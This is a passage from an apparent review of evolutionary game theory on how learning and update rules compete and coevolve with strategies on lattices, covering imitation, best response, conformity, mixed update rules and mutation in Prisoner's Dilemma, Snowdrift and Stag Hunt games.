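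On the square lattice, a single noise level eventually took over, even where cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. It was close, but not identical, to the level that gives the most cooperation. On the Kagome lattice, where noise harms cooperation at higher values of the temptation T, the lowest available noise level took over when T was above about 1.18. Below that, either of two noise levels could take over, depending on the range of levels present at the start.

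Selection favours the rules that support cooperation much more consistently here than in the contest between replicators and unconditional imitators. One likely reason is that no noise level makes players slower to change their rule. At any noise level K, a player's chances of copying a neighbour who earned a given amount more and one who earned the same amount less add up to 1. A player who meets richer and poorer neighbours equally often therefore copies half the time, so no noise level gains an advantage from slow copying.

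The agreement holds only if some cooperation survives. When every initial noise level was too high or too low to sustain cooperation, cooperators died out and all payoffs became zero. Noise levels then spread by chance, as strategies do in the voter model.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) reports a different pattern for the intensity of selection, which grows without limit in many Prisoner's Dilemmas and settles at a finite value in many Snowdrift games. In some Stag Hunts, the population splits into groups with different intensities.

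In an older model, rules spread more slowly and deliberately. Kirchkamp (1998), in *Simultaneous Evolution of Learning Rules and Strategies*, let players on a lattice revise their strategies about every 24 rounds but their rules only about every 4,000. To choose a new rule, a player fitted a curve to its neighbours' rules and average payoffs and took the rule at the peak. The game changed every 2,000 rounds, and players could use strategies that responded to past moves.

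In Kirchkamp's model, each rule set the probability of switching to a sampled neighbour's strategy as a constant plus a weighted sum of the player's own payoff and the neighbour's, limited to between 0 and 1. The replicator rule belongs to this family, with equal and opposite weights, but it did not become dominant. In the long run, 96.3% of players gave more weight to their own payoff than to the neighbour's, compared with half at the start. Kirchkamp calls this "suspicion" and argues that it arises because a neighbour's success may depend on that neighbour's own neighbours. For the same reason, Schlag's argument for proportional imitation does not carry over to networks.

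The evolved rules also led to less cooperation. When all players copied a sampled neighbour whenever it earned more than they did, most players cooperated in 30.3% of 142 Prisoner's Dilemmas. When the rules evolved, most players cooperated in 10.2% of 137.

Kirchkamp acknowledges that the procedure for selecting rules is imposed from outside, as it must be in every model of this kind. Replacing the curve used in that procedure with simple copying of successful neighbours gave similar results. How fast rules evolve relative to strategies may matter more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reports that learners who judge strategies by their immediate payoffs prevail if learning rules evolve about as fast as strategies, but lose in most games if the rules evolve much more slowly. Rules spread as fast as strategies in Moyano and Sánchez's model, but more than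 a hundred times more slowly in Kirchkamp's.

In these contests, the modeller assumes how players revise their update rules instead of how they revise their strategies, and that assumption can change which rule wins.

### Imitation against best response

The contests on lattices and networks described so far involved only imitative rules. In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) set the Fermi rule against a noisy version of best response on a square lattice with four neighbours. As in the work of Szabó and colleagues, players copied strategies and rules in separate steps. Danku and colleagues left out the Prisoner's Dilemma because it practically always ended in full defection.

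In Snowdrift, best response took over in most games, and imitation won only when T was close to 1. The winning rule was usually the one that earns players more when everyone uses it. Best response lets cooperators and defectors alternate in a chequerboard pattern, and errors in copying do not break up this pattern.

If best response carries a cost, the winning rule can change repeatedly as the temptation T rises. With S = 0.8 and a cost of 0.1 per round, imitation won at T = 1.15, best response at 1.45, imitation again at 1.7 and best response again at 1.9. Knowing which rule wins in one Snowdrift game therefore helps little in predicting the winner in another, even when the temptation differs only slightly.

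In the Stag Hunt, imitation generally won, and it extended full cooperation to games where best response leads to defection. With T = 0.35 and S = −0.7, a defector on a straight border has one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.35. It would earn 1 + 3S = −1.1 by cooperating, so under best response it keeps defecting. The cooperator opposite earns 3 + S = 2.3, so if the two compare payoffs, the defector is almost certain to adopt the cooperator's rule. If that rule is imitation, the defector can then copy the cooperator's strategy too. A thin layer of imitating defectors forms along the border, and cooperators advance through it.

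Subtracting a small amount, 0.02, from the payoffs of players who imitated allowed all four combinations of strategy and rule to coexist in some of these games. Imitating cooperators invaded defectors who used best response, those defectors invaded cooperators who used best response, and the best-response cooperators invaded the imitating cooperators, whose payoffs were reduced.

Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, used a similar design to test the Fermi rule against conformity, in which players tend to adopt the majority strategy among their neighbours. Conformists could settle on either strategy, but they earn 4 per player in cooperating regions and nothing in defecting ones. Players who compare payoffs therefore adopt conformity mainly from cooperators. At T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, all players became cooperating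 conformists, whereas the Fermi rule alone leaves a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Competition between the rules also widened the range of full cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but it did not help cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Mixed populations and mutation

Some researchers mix update rules without letting them compete, which shows the effect of the mixture itself. In *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules* (Szolnoki and Danku, 2018), a share q of updates follows death-birth updating and the rest follow the Fermi rule. A player's learning capacity evolves instead of its update rule. This capacity is a factor of 1 or 0.1 that multiplies the player's chance of imitating.

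When each update drew its rule at random, players with the low capacity won, and cooperation survived at much higher temptations. With q = 0.2, one update in five is death-birth, but if imitation succeeds only a tenth as often, death-birth accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%, of the updates that take effect. When each player kept one rule permanently, this benefit vanished, and cooperation survived only if death-birth players were common enough to form a connected network of their own.

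Whether players keep their update rules or redraw them may help to reconcile two earlier findings. Mixing unconditional imitation with the replicator rule helped cooperation in the work of Roca and colleagues, where players redrew their rule at each revision, but harmed it in Moyano and Sánchez's simulations, where each player had a permanent rule. The games and lattices also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

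Szolnoki and Danku also found that high teaching capacity, meaning that others readily copy a player, can spread at the expense of cooperation. A population of poor teachers cooperated more than one of good teachers, but the good teachers won when the two competed directly at T = 1.4 and q = 0.4.

Adding players who do not imitate usually reduces cooperation. Amaral and Javarone (2017) found in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* that such players can destroy the clusters of cooperators that imitators depend on, especially near the payoffs where cooperation collapses. Mutation, in which a player occasionally adopts a random strategy, has a similar effect because it puts defectors inside these clusters.

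Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, combined mutation with a mix of update rules on a lattice of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Some players used the Fermi rule and the others used aspiration dynamics, and no player switched rules. Mutation and mixing the rules mostly lowered cooperation, which fell most in populations with many Fermi players.

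The exception was frequent mutation combined with low aspirations. When 10% of updates were random and players aspired to only 0.1 per game, a mixed population often cooperated more than the average of the two pure populations, weighted by each rule's share. A cooperator with this aspiration is satisfied with a total payoff of 0.8, so one cooperating neighbour is usually enough to keep it cooperating. At an aspiration of 0.5, it needs at least four. Players with low aspirations therefore keep cooperating after mutation breaks up the imitators' clusters, which benefits neighbouring imitators.

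As a next step, Takesue suggests letting the rules themselves spread under mutation. Kirchkamp's model already included random changes in both strategies and rules, at rates from 0 to 0.7. At every rate, players on average still gave their own payoff more weight than their neighbour's.
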